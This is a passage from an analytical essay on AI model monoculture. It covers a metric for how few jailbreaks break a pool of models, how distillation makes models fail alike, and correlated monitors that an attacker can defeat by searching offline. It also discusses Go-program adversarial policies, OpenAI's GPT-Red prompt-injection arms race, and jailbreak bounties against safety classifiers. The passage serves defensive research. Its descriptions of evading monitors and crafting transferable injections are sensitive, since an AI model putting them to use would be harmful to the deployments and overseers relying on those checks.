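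Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues introduced systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) in October 2026 to tell these cases apart. SAR is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. In symbols, let *M* be the number of models and *C*(*x*) the set of models that an adversarial input *x* breaks. If δ is the share of models allowed to survive, then

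SAR = (1/*M*) × min { |*V*| : |⋃ *C*(*x*)| ≥ (1 − δ)*M* }

where *V* is a collection of attacks, |*V*| is how many it contains, and the union ⋃ takes in every model that at least one of them breaks. A low value means that a few attacks are enough. If no collection of attacks can break the required share, SAR is 1 by definition. That is also the score of a pool in which every model can be broken but needs its own attack, so a score of 1 doesn't by itself mean that a pool is safe.

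Take a pool of six models, A to F, and suppose only three attacks exist.

| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, E |
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 3 | D, E, F |

Attacks 2 and 3 together break all six models, so SAR is 2/6, or 0.33, when the attacker must break every model. Attack 1 alone is enough to break four of the six, so SAR is 1/6, or 0.17, when the attacker needs to break only four. Plotting SAR for every value of δ gives a profile of the pool.

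This is the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every item. It is easy with three attacks, but no known method solves every large case quickly. With real models there is no list to choose from, because each attack has to be found by a search. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy procedure. It searches for one input that breaks as many of the models as possible, sets the broken models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. If a joint search breaks nothing, the procedure attacks one model alone, and drops that model if this also fails.

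The greedy choice can be wasteful. In the example it starts with attack 1, which breaks the most models, and then needs attack 2 for model C and attack 3 for model F. It reports three attacks when two would do. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this waste. If *k*\* is the true minimum and *k̂* the greedy count, then

*k*\* ≤ *k̂* ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) *k*\*

where τ is the number of models that have to be broken. The number α describes the quality of the search: each attack it finds breaks at least a fraction α of the remaining models that the best possible attack would. With eight models and a perfect search (α = 1), the greedy count can be up to 3.1 times too high. If the search does half as well as the best possible one, it can be 5.2 times too high.

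Nobody can measure α, however, because that requires knowing the best attack that exists. The theorem limits the error from choosing attacks greedily, but not the error from attacks the search misses. The estimated SAR is therefore an upper bound, and a pool may be easier to break than it suggests.

### What distillation did to the pools

In the cleanest experiment, researchers trained 20 classifiers of handwritten digits with different designs and training regimes, then trained all 20 further on 240,000 pictures labelled by a single teacher network. Breaking 85% of the classifiers then took substantially fewer attacks, although the success rate against individual classifiers did not noticeably change. The classifiers had become more alike in how they failed, as expected from the experiments on distillation and transfer.

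The researchers trained two pools of language models on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus. They tested 100 harmful requests on each pool and searched for suffixes that would break several models at once. The table gives the average number of attacks per request.

| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1's answers | After Claude's answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
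| Eight models, break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

At $50,000 per search, the cost of breaking all eight models would fall from about $270,000 to $191,000. An attacker who wants money would probably stop before breaking all eight, because the later searches cost more per victim. In the original pool, breaking the first four models took about two attacks, and breaking the other four took more than three. Breaking half of the six-model pool took little more than one attack even before the distillation. Five of those six were Qwen models, so that pool had less diversity to lose.

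Shared flaws may not have caused the whole decline. The researchers count a model that complies with the plain request as broken without any attack. If distillation weakens a model's refusals, as it did with the medical model Meditron, an attacker needs fewer attacks to break the pool even if its models have no more flaws in common. The paper's appendix also lists the starting versions of six distilled models as base models, which had no safety training, so distillation changed much more about them than which model they had learned from. A fairer comparison would train each model in a second pool on a different teacher's answers and check whether that pool's SAR fell less.

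A third pool, of ten small language models, provides some evidence that weaker refusals aren't the only cause. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered the pool's SAR, measured at 85% of the models, by 15.0%, but lowered the models' average individual robustness by only 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier in training. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much of the fall came from shared flaws.

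All these models are open-weight and fairly small, with at most about 32 billion parameters. The main results come from one kind of suffix search, though the researchers report the same trend with other methods. They had full access to every model in a pool and attacked the models without the instructions and filters of a real deployment. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Nobody has yet published measurements of this effect for the hosted models that most companies use.

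### How concentrated use is now

Outsiders can't easily count how many companies depend on each model. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that applications built on the few dominant models, mostly from the United States and China, affect billions of people. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had called the market highly concentrated and found little research on how to predict or reduce single points of failure. The main reason for this concentration is cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that only well-resourced developers can afford to build the most advanced models, so many AI agents will probably run on a few similar ones.

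Better measurements exist for models that people run themselves and leave open to the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that the security company and Censys, an internet-scanning company, found 175,108 such computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. They were spread across 130 countries and found over 293 days. About 23,000 of these hosts were online persistently and accounted for most of the activity. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days online. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts.

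To fit a model on an ordinary computer, people usually compress it by rounding its parameters to fewer digits. One compressed format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of the hosts. SentinelOne calls this a monoculture, but different models in the same format still have different parameters. The shared format would matter if there were a flaw in how compressed models handle certain text. It also helps an attacker who knows which model a host runs, because the attacker can often download the same compressed file, with identical rounded parameters.

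The software that runs these models may also lack variety. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) examined 320,012 exposed AI services and found that they relied on a limited set of software frameworks, often in the default configuration. Over 48% of the hosts in SentinelOne's study advertised that their models could use tools, so an attacker who hijacked one could do more than make it produce bad text.

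These scans are a biased sample because they cover only services that anyone can reach from the internet, many of them probably hobby projects or mistakes. They miss hosted models and those behind company firewalls. A model family also includes several sizes and versions, so two hosts that run Llama may not run the same model. But a model doesn't need a large share to be worth attacking. One that ran on 1% of the 23,000 persistent hosts would have 230 deployments, more than four times the 50 victims at which the attacker in the example breaks even. However, the typical hobbyist would yield much less than $1,000, and at $100 per victim the same search would lose money.

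## When is one shared model easier to defend than many?

People first argued this question over Microsoft Windows, which had 94% of the US consumer market in 2002. In September 2003 seven security specialists, including Schneier, warned about this dominance in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), published through a trade association that had criticised Microsoft during its antitrust case. *CyberInsecurity* argued that only two kinds of attack threaten a whole society. One hits a unique and indispensable target, such as an airport's flight control. A country can protect such targets because it knows where they are and can concentrate its experts there. The other is a cascade, in which each compromised computer attacks the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread this way. They required little guesswork about each new target because nearly all computers had the same flaws.

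Backups protect against random breakdowns, as a spare generator does for a hospital, but they don't stop a cascade, because a worm can infect the spare computers too if they have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues concluded that only real differences between computers could limit such an attack, and that governments should start by diversifying their own.

Geer repeated the argument in a magazine article, *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), which appeared with a reply by Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft. Aucsmith answered that companies standardise because one kind of computer is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and that a company with several kinds would have to write its own programs several times. He pointed out that airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. The comparison works well for costs but less well for security, because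 nobody is searching aircraft for a defect in order to ground every fleet on the same day.

Schneier gradually moved towards Aucsmith's position. A few years after signing the report, he told eWeek that a monoculture was less secure but cheaper. In 2010, he listed three objections to the report's argument.

His first point was that computers are not as alike as potatoes. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%, because the rest had different defences and settings. If an exploit against a shared AI model reached only 1% of the 1,000 companies, an attacker would spend $50,000 on a search to collect $10,000. But Storm spread largely through email attachments, so its reach depended partly on how many people opened them. An attacker with a private copy of a model can also test an exploit on a hundred imitation deployments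 first, which should raise the share of companies it reaches well above Storm's 1%.

The second objection was Aucsmith's point about cost. A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs more expertise, though not twice as much.

Schneier's third objection was that two systems are little better than one. He drew a comparison with South American potatoes, which are resilient because there are hundreds of varieties. Simulations from George Mason University lend this some support. According to Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), they showed the danger rising sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the computers in communication with one another. If two platforms split the market equally, both would exceed that threshold, but with three equal platforms none would. So Schneier may have been right about two systems and too pessimistic about three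 or four. However, the simulations cover only attacks that spread from machine to machine, and an attacker who emails every company directly doesn't need the attack to spread.

Schneier added that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so adding a second system gives attackers another way in. Whether that matters depends on the attacker's goal.

### Breaking one model or all of them

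Suppose a company uses a different model in each of five departments, and all five can read the same customer file. An attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each model, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance of compromising all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the departments shared one model with the same 10% chance of compromise, and an exploit worked in every department, both figures would be 10%.

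| What the attacker needs to break | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

The company would do better with a single model if the attacker wants to steal the file, because succeeding against any one of the five models is enough. Variety helps a great deal when the attacker wants to stop the whole company from working, since that requires succeeding against all five.

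Halvar Flake, a security researcher who wrote exploits, argued in 2005 that running several operating systems can make data easier to steal. *Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005), a blog post, quotes Flake's example of a valuable file stored on a few randomly chosen computers in an organisation. If the computers all run one operating system, a thief needs an exploit for that system, but if they run several, an exploit for any system that holds a copy is enough. "Joy. Please diversify!" Flake wrote. The post replies that organisations also need to keep their data, and if a worm wipes every computer that runs one operating system, copies on the others survive.

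Diversity therefore tends to hurt an organisation trying to keep a secret and help a society that needs some of its hospitals to stay open. Geer's essay *The Evolution of Security* (acmqueue, 2007) draws a parallel with honeybees, whose queens mate with about 12 males and so produce a genetically varied workforce. In an experiment the essay describes, varied colonies were as likely to catch a disease as uniform ones, but more of their workers survived it. This suits a colony, which can spare some workers, but it would not suit a company with five copies of a secret, because losing one copy to a thief is as bad as losing them all.

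The figure of one in 100,000 holds only if the models fail independently, which they don't in a vulnerability monoculture of the kind that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an attacker finds a flaw common to all five models, and each model's total risk is still 10%. The chance of breaking at least one falls slightly, from 41% to 36%, but the chance of breaking all five rises from one in 100,000 to one in 50. A small overlap therefore removes nearly all of the protection that diversity gives against losing every model, but very little of the added risk of losing at least one.

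### Configuration, technology and trust

Birman and Schneider reached a more detailed answer at their October 2007 Air Force workshop. The 18 speakers came from universities and companies, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. Their report sorts attacks by who introduced the flaw.

A configuration attack exploits a mistake made in installing or setting up the software. A monoculture helps against these attacks because experts can work out one locked-down configuration and put it on every machine. If every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly have set one up wrongly. A technology attack exploits an error made by the software's developers, and a monoculture makes this worse because every copy has the same error. A trust attack exploits a bad assumption made by the network's designers, typically that machines inside the network can safely trust one another. Diversity makes trust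 attacks easier because, as Flake argues, the attacker can break into the weakest machine and exploit the other machines' trust in it.

Birman and Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture. They believed that configuration errors were by far the largest source of weakness at the time, though they acknowledged that nobody had given the participants data on this. They also expected that attackers who could no longer exploit bad configurations would turn to technology and trust attacks, so the Air Force would need new defences, including artificial diversity, soon after it standardised.

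For AI, the counterpart of a configuration error is a mistake in a deployment's instructions, tools or filters. A company might give its email assistant access to payroll records it never needs, or leave out a safety classifier. Sharing a model doesn't prevent these mistakes. The 1,000 companies in the example have the same θ, but each writes its own *sᵢ*, so there are still 1,000 chances to get it wrong. They get the benefit the workshop described only if they share the whole product and its vendor chooses the settings. Companies that share only the model take on the extra risk of technology attacks without getting better configuration.

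It is also harder to say what a good configuration is for a model than for an ordinary computer. An expert can check that a computer has closed an unneeded network connection, but the experiments with personalities showed that nobody can tell by reading a model's instructions how they will affect its resistance to attack. An expert team would have to test each set of instructions, which is another reason to have fewer of them.

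Technology attacks correspond to adversarial inputs that exploit flaws in a model's parameters. The main difference is that no programmer wrote the flaw. The vendor of an ordinary program can usually find and correct the faulty lines, while a model's developer has to train the behaviour away and then check whether it has gone. A shared model therefore has all the risks of a technology monoculture, and repairs to it are less dependable.

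Prompt injection fits more than one class of attack. It looks like a trust attack, since the assistant treats a stranger's email as trustworthy. It is also a technology flaw, because the model itself confuses trusted and untrusted text. The network's designer contributes by letting the assistant act on what it reads. Birman and Schneider's answer to trust attacks was to give each part of a network only the permissions it needs. This helps against prompt injection too, since an assistant that can't send files outside the company is safer whether or not other assistants share its model.

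Geer's 2005 article contains a calculation that shows how much internal trust can cost. If one infected computer leads to the infection of the whole company, and each of *y* computers has an independent risk *x*, then the company's risk is

1 − (1 − *x*)*ʸ*

For a company with 5,000 computers, the chance that at least one is infected reaches 50% when each computer's risk is only 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 computers, the figure is 1 in 144,000. The same would apply to 5,000 employees whose AI assistants read outside email and act on one another's messages. The formula applies whether or not the computers are alike, although Geer used it to argue against monoculture. The danger depends on how easily an infection spreads once it is inside, and assistants built on different models can also spread one if they trust each other's messages.

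Companies that avoid a shared model may still end up sharing a standard. Birman and Schneider counted standards as a form of monoculture, because flaws in how a standard works appear in every product that follows it. If five different models accept instructions from the same kind of tool in the same way, a weakness in that method could affect all five.

### Many copies watching for one another

The defender's advantage discussed so far comes from concentrating money and skill. The copies in a large monoculture can also share the work of detection. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis (2005) asked in *Application Communities* whether thousands of copies of the same program could protect one another.

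They considered it too slow to check a whole program, because running it in an emulator that inspects each step for errors before carrying it out takes about 30 times as long. They therefore had each member of the community check a small slice and run the rest normally. When a member catches a fault, such as an attempt to write outside the permitted memory, it undoes the changes that part of the program made and alerts the others. All the members then start checking that part, and those that have already failed restart with the protection in place.

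Locasto and colleagues timed the Apache web server with slices of different sizes and worked out how many members each size would require.

| Members needed to cover the program | Slowdown for each member |
|---|---|
| 15 | 73% |
| 30 | 38% |
| 635 | 30% |
| 1,135 | 8% |
| 3,973 | 13% |
| 15,893 | 6% |

A group gets most of the saving by the time it has 1,135 members, about the size of the population in the example. A group of 15 could hardly sustain the scheme, while members of a group of 15,893 would barely notice it. The rise at 3,973 members is probably measurement noise.

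However, covering the whole program doesn't protect every member. In the paper's illustration, Alice checks one part of the program and Bob another, so an attack on Alice's part gets past Bob. Suppose 1,000 members each check 1% of the program, with ten watching each part. An attacker who targets members one at a time in random order will, on average, compromise 90 before reaching one who is watching the attacked part. The remaining 909 are then safe. If the attacker targets everyone within the same minute, only the ten watchers escape. Offline search makes a simultaneous attack more attractive because the attacker can finish the exploit before anyone sees it, without first testing it on a few victims.

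A later system called VERNIER used the similarity between machines to diagnose attacks. In *Homogeneity as an Advantage*, Briesemeister, Dawson and colleagues released a new email worm among 20 identically configured Windows desktops, and the system returned them all to normal in under three minutes without human help. It compared the files and settings of affected machines with those of unaffected ones. Because the machines were otherwise alike, any difference was probably connected with the attack. Among 20 dissimilar machines, there would have been too many unrelated differences to identify the ones that mattered. One of VERNIER's detectors also raised an alarm when the same unknown file began to appear on machine after machine.

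The test used only twenty laboratory computers, and the method assumes that most machines are still healthy when the comparison starts. Detection was also easier for both systems than it is for the defender of a language model, because a program that writes outside its permitted memory has plainly gone wrong, while an assistant that emails a document to an outside address may be doing its job. Locasto and colleagues also assumed that members would cooperate honestly, and left open what happens when an attacker has taken over some of them.

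### What a hosted provider can see

The provider of a hosted model needs volunteers less, because every customer's requests already pass through its servers. Suppose the attacker's email reaches 300 of the 1,000 companies, and a monitor has a 1% chance of recognising it each time. A single company would almost certainly miss it. A provider that checked all 300 separately would catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, and could then block it for everyone. The provider could also look for the pattern that VERNIER used. Near-identical messages in 300 unrelated inboxes, each followed by an outgoing file, would be suspicious even if no single case was.

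Providers already compare activity across accounts to catch distillation, but those accounts belong to the people copying the model. To catch a prompt injection, a provider has to inspect the confidential email of honest customers, some of whom may refuse to allow it. The provider can't do this at all when customers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

The 95% figure also assumes that the monitor's 300 chances are independent. They won't be if the same monitoring model looks at the same message 300 times. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical study, describes this as a defensive monoculture: monitors built on one foundation model have a blind spot in common. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two monitors, then by a standard formula the average of *N* monitors is only as informative as

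*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 monitors are worth fewer than ten. An attacker who has a copy of the monitor can do worse damage, by searching offline for a message that it never recognises. All 300 checks then fail together.

The same study also finds that, in its model, better detection reduces the harm from attacks that defenders can see and reverse, but raises the harm from those they can't, because attackers switch from one to the other. This result comes from mathematics, not observed attacks, but it matches what Birman and Schneider expected of attackers who lose their easiest targets. The study recommends using defensive AI mainly for prevention, such as finding and removing permissions that an attacker could abuse, and building monitors on different models instead of adding copies of one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a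 software company using one model family to write, defend and test its code gets no independent check, and that an attack that deceives the model that writes the code may also deceive the one that tests it.

A company can therefore share a model for its main work and still use an unrelated one as the monitor. When compromising any one model was enough, each extra model added risk because it could open the file. A monitor that can only raise an alarm and has no access of its own doesn't add a way in. The attacker has to get past both models, so using different ones makes the attack harder.

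*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that any detector will sometimes flag legitimate text, and that a central detector will give every customer the same false alarms. According to the survey, developers will probably be able to correct such systematic errors fairly easily, but they are unlikely to give unusual cases much priority.

Providers could also pool their findings with one another. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance planned a Shared AI Findings Exchange. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the rating reflects what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works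 and how easy it is to use. A common scale would help a company with hundreds of reports decide which to deal with first. But a report about one model helps the owner of another mainly if the attack transfers, so such cooperation is most useful where the models are already alike.

### When the defender's case holds

Let *q* be the chance that an attacker breaks a shared model, and *p* the chance for each of *k* independent alternatives. An organisation that wants to keep one secret is better off with the shared model if

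*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With five alternatives at 10% each, the right-hand side is 41%, so the shared model could be four times as easy to break as any of the others and still protect the file equally well. This condition is very easy to meet, which explains why a company's own security staff will usually prefer to standardise.

For a regulator who needs at least one of five hospitals to stay open, the shared model is better only if *q* is less than the chance that all five alternatives fail together. If the alternatives are independent, that chance is one in 100,000, and the adaptive attacks on published defences give no reason to think that any language model is that secure. If they have the 2% chance of a common flaw assumed earlier, *q* only needs to be below 2%, which a well-funded team might conceivably achieve. The case for sharing is therefore stronger when the available models are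 more alike, because sharing then gives up less diversity.

Both conditions treat *q* as fixed, but *q* depends on how the companies share the model. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot share a whole product, so one vendor can choose safe settings, watch for attacks on all of them and repair the service centrally. If an attack spreads over several days, the vendor can use what it learns from the first victims to protect the rest. If 1,000 companies download the same open-weight model and set it up themselves, one exploit may still work against most of them. But their 1,000 configurations vary in quality, and nobody can notice the attack on the first company in time to warn the second.

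## Can the defender find the flaws first?

The developer of a shared model can search it for flaws before anyone else has a copy. Whether this head start is enough depends partly on how many flaws there are. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson worked out the odds for a large program such as Windows 2000. He assumed that it had a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. In his example, Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

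With a million such bugs, one turns up about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in a year and Brian finds 10,000. (The paper prints 100,000 for Brian, which doesn't follow from the hours it gives.) Since all the bugs are equally hard to find, Paddy's could be any of the million. The chance that Brian has already found it is

*D* / *M*

where *D* is the number of bugs the defender has found and *M* is the total. That comes to 1%, or 10% with the printed figure. Brian has done 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and probably still doesn't know about the one bug that matters. His position gets worse as Paddy finds more, because he has to know about all of them. Even a defender who had found 90% of all bugs would have only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of knowing an attacker's ten.

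If Brian had to divide his hours among 1,000 different programs of this size, he would find about ten bugs in each and have a 0.001% chance of having found Paddy's. Sharing one program raises that chance a thousandfold, to 1%, but Paddy's bug would still be open 99% of the time.

Anderson considered three ways around this problem. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but then Paddy just needs 100 helpers. One fix may remove many bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a whole type of error. Or the developer can make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. An AI agent's permissions can work like this. If a short piece of ordinary code stops the email assistant from sending files outside the company, only that code, not the model, has to be correct.

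### When both sides search harder

Releasing a model's parameters makes it easier for everyone to search. A year after the first paper, Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that this kind of openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. He started from a pattern engineers had observed in large programs. After *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance of a failure in the next hour is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

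Suppose that hiding the source code makes each hour of testing only 1/λ as effective. The defender's *t* hours then count as *t*/λ, so more bugs remain, and a fully effective hour of testing would find a failure with probability λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker's hours are also only 1/λ as effective, so the probability returns to *K*/*t*.

The two effects cancel only if both sides have the same access. The developer of a hosted model can test it with full access while outsiders can only send it inputs, so the attacker's chance falls to *K*/(λ*t*). An open-weight developer loses this advantage after release and can only hope that outsiders report enough flaws to make up for it. Anderson thought the head start was small for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon did far more testing than the vendor's staff. He also noted that a program can seem very reliable after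 one person has tested it at length, yet a second person can then quickly find several bugs. A large search by one team therefore cannot replace testing by a variety of searchers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simplest model a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*. The attacker can then expect to have

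*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that still work. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Working flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. It starts to help the defender once the defender has found half the flaws, because fewer and fewer are left to fix. Brian, the defender, has found only 10,000 of the million bugs, so he is still far from that point.

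Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggested that automated tools might make this happen. That seems plausible for AI, since attackers and developers can now use the same language models to write attacks. A developer should therefore run every publicly available search tool on its own model, even if it has a better tool of its own. But the result in the last row of the table holds only if the number of flaws is fixed and no new ones appear, and it isn't obvious that a language model satisfies either condition.

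### Do a model's flaws run out?

A programmer can usually remove an ordinary bug by correcting particular lines of code. A model has no faulty lines to correct, because it learns from examples where to draw the boundary between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. As CNAS explains, better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so some inputs will always fall on the wrong side. Further training moves the boundary, and correcting it in one place may make it worse in another.

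The number of flaws also depends on what counts as one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible attack texts of 20 tokens, and if even a tiny fraction of them work, there are too many working attacks for anyone to test. But millions of those texts may exploit the same weakness, and training against a few hundred may stop the rest. This would be Anderson's second way out, one fix for many bugs, but it works only if the model generalises from the attacks its developer found to those the developer missed.

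Duplicate reports could show whether undiscovered weaknesses are running out. Suppose a developer knows of 100 weaknesses, and outsiders who search independently report 20. If the developer already knew ten of those 20, then *D*/*M* is about one half and there are about 200 weaknesses in all. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and counting the marked fish in a later catch. The estimated total will be too low if everyone uses similar tools, because they will all miss the same weaknesses.

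It would also be informative if new searches took more and more effort after each round of fixes. These searches have to adapt to the repaired model, because replaying old attacks measures only whether the model has learned those attacks. The adaptive searches that broke 12 published defences showed how misleading such replays can be.

### Nine rounds of Go

The board game Go allows a controlled version of this test because every game has a clear winner. By 2022 the program KataGo played far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This was almost pure offline search, because the attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run the copy's neural network on any position, though it couldn't see the weights.

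The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early, which worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. They then trained another attacker, which learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker is otherwise weak enough that amateurs beat it.

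The attacker, unchanged, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. It was at a disadvantage because it chose its moves by predicting what KataGo would do. A Go expert on the team learned the ring trick from records of the games and used it to beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. Other people used it to beat several more programs. As with jailbreaks, the strategy transferred much better than the exact moves.

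KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the old attacker couldn't win one game in 50 against a new version that searched only lightly. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won almost half its games, even when KataGo searched much more deeply.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds of training. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The third was a professional-level Go program that they built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's,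 in case the network's design caused the weakness.

The table combines results from both papers. The last column matters because KataGo is harder to beat when it examines more positions before each move, and it already surpasses the best humans at 4,096 positions.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 97% | 4,096 |
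| The same | Ring | 72% | 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same | New trick, getting KataGo to give up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same | Newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
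| The same | Newly trained attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 78% | 65,536 |

The newly trained attacker is the fairest test of the arms race, because it had never played against the versions from the intermediate rounds. It was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked, and it won 81% of its games at the lower search setting. It also rediscovered the ring. After nine rounds, KataGo had learned to deal with particular kinds of ring, but not with rings in general, which human amateurs easily learn to handle.

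These results show some signs of depletion. The new attacker almost never won once KataGo examined 4,096 positions, whereas the original had won nearly every game at that setting. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. A defender who could obtain attacks with less computing power could therefore run many more rounds, and the researchers thought that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

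Go ought to be an easy case for the defender, because the attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo plays better than any human. In other ways, defending KataGo is harder than defending an email assistant, because it can't decline to play a suspicious opponent or ask a person for help. These experiments also ended in 2024 and used far less computing power than AI developers now use for the same idea.

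### An arms race at OpenAI

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model of the same name to find prompt injections. As in the Go experiments, attacker and defender improved by competing. GPT-Red could try a draft attack on the defending model, read the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version. It earned a reward if the final attack worked, while the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The final training run took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model.

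In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders. They also took the attacks that an early version of the attacker found on each of nine models and tried them on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

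OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the training generalised, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also left whole areas of work, such as coding, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these tests. Resistance to attacks in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. In scenarios taken from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded.

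This is better generalisation than KataGo showed, but OpenAI used the same attacker to train the model and to set most of the tests. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 during a test, but it had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo also did well against the attackers it had trained against, then lost to new ones. The comparable test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 from the start. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find types of attack that GPT-Red never considered, and that robustness "remains far from solved".

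At about the same time, another research group independently discovered the attack that imitates a model's reasoning. This is encouraging for defenders because duplicates of this kind would show that a developer was catching up, but we can't determine *D*/*M* from a single case.

### Hours to a jailbreak

Testers often measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on several versions of Anthropic's safety classifiers. Participants in a bounty programme could query the protected model and had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the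 detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Queries | Serious flaws | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None |

Participants reported their own hours. The final version, published in January 2026, combined a classifier of this kind with a check on the model's internal activations. In more than 1,700 hours (198,000 attempts, according to CNAS), nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

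Finding no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries is weaker evidence of the final version's robustness than it looks. Participants found four in 695,000 queries against the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. The final version also had the lowest rate of serious flaws. But the third version in the table had no known universal jailbreaks either, until experts outside the bounty programme found some with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

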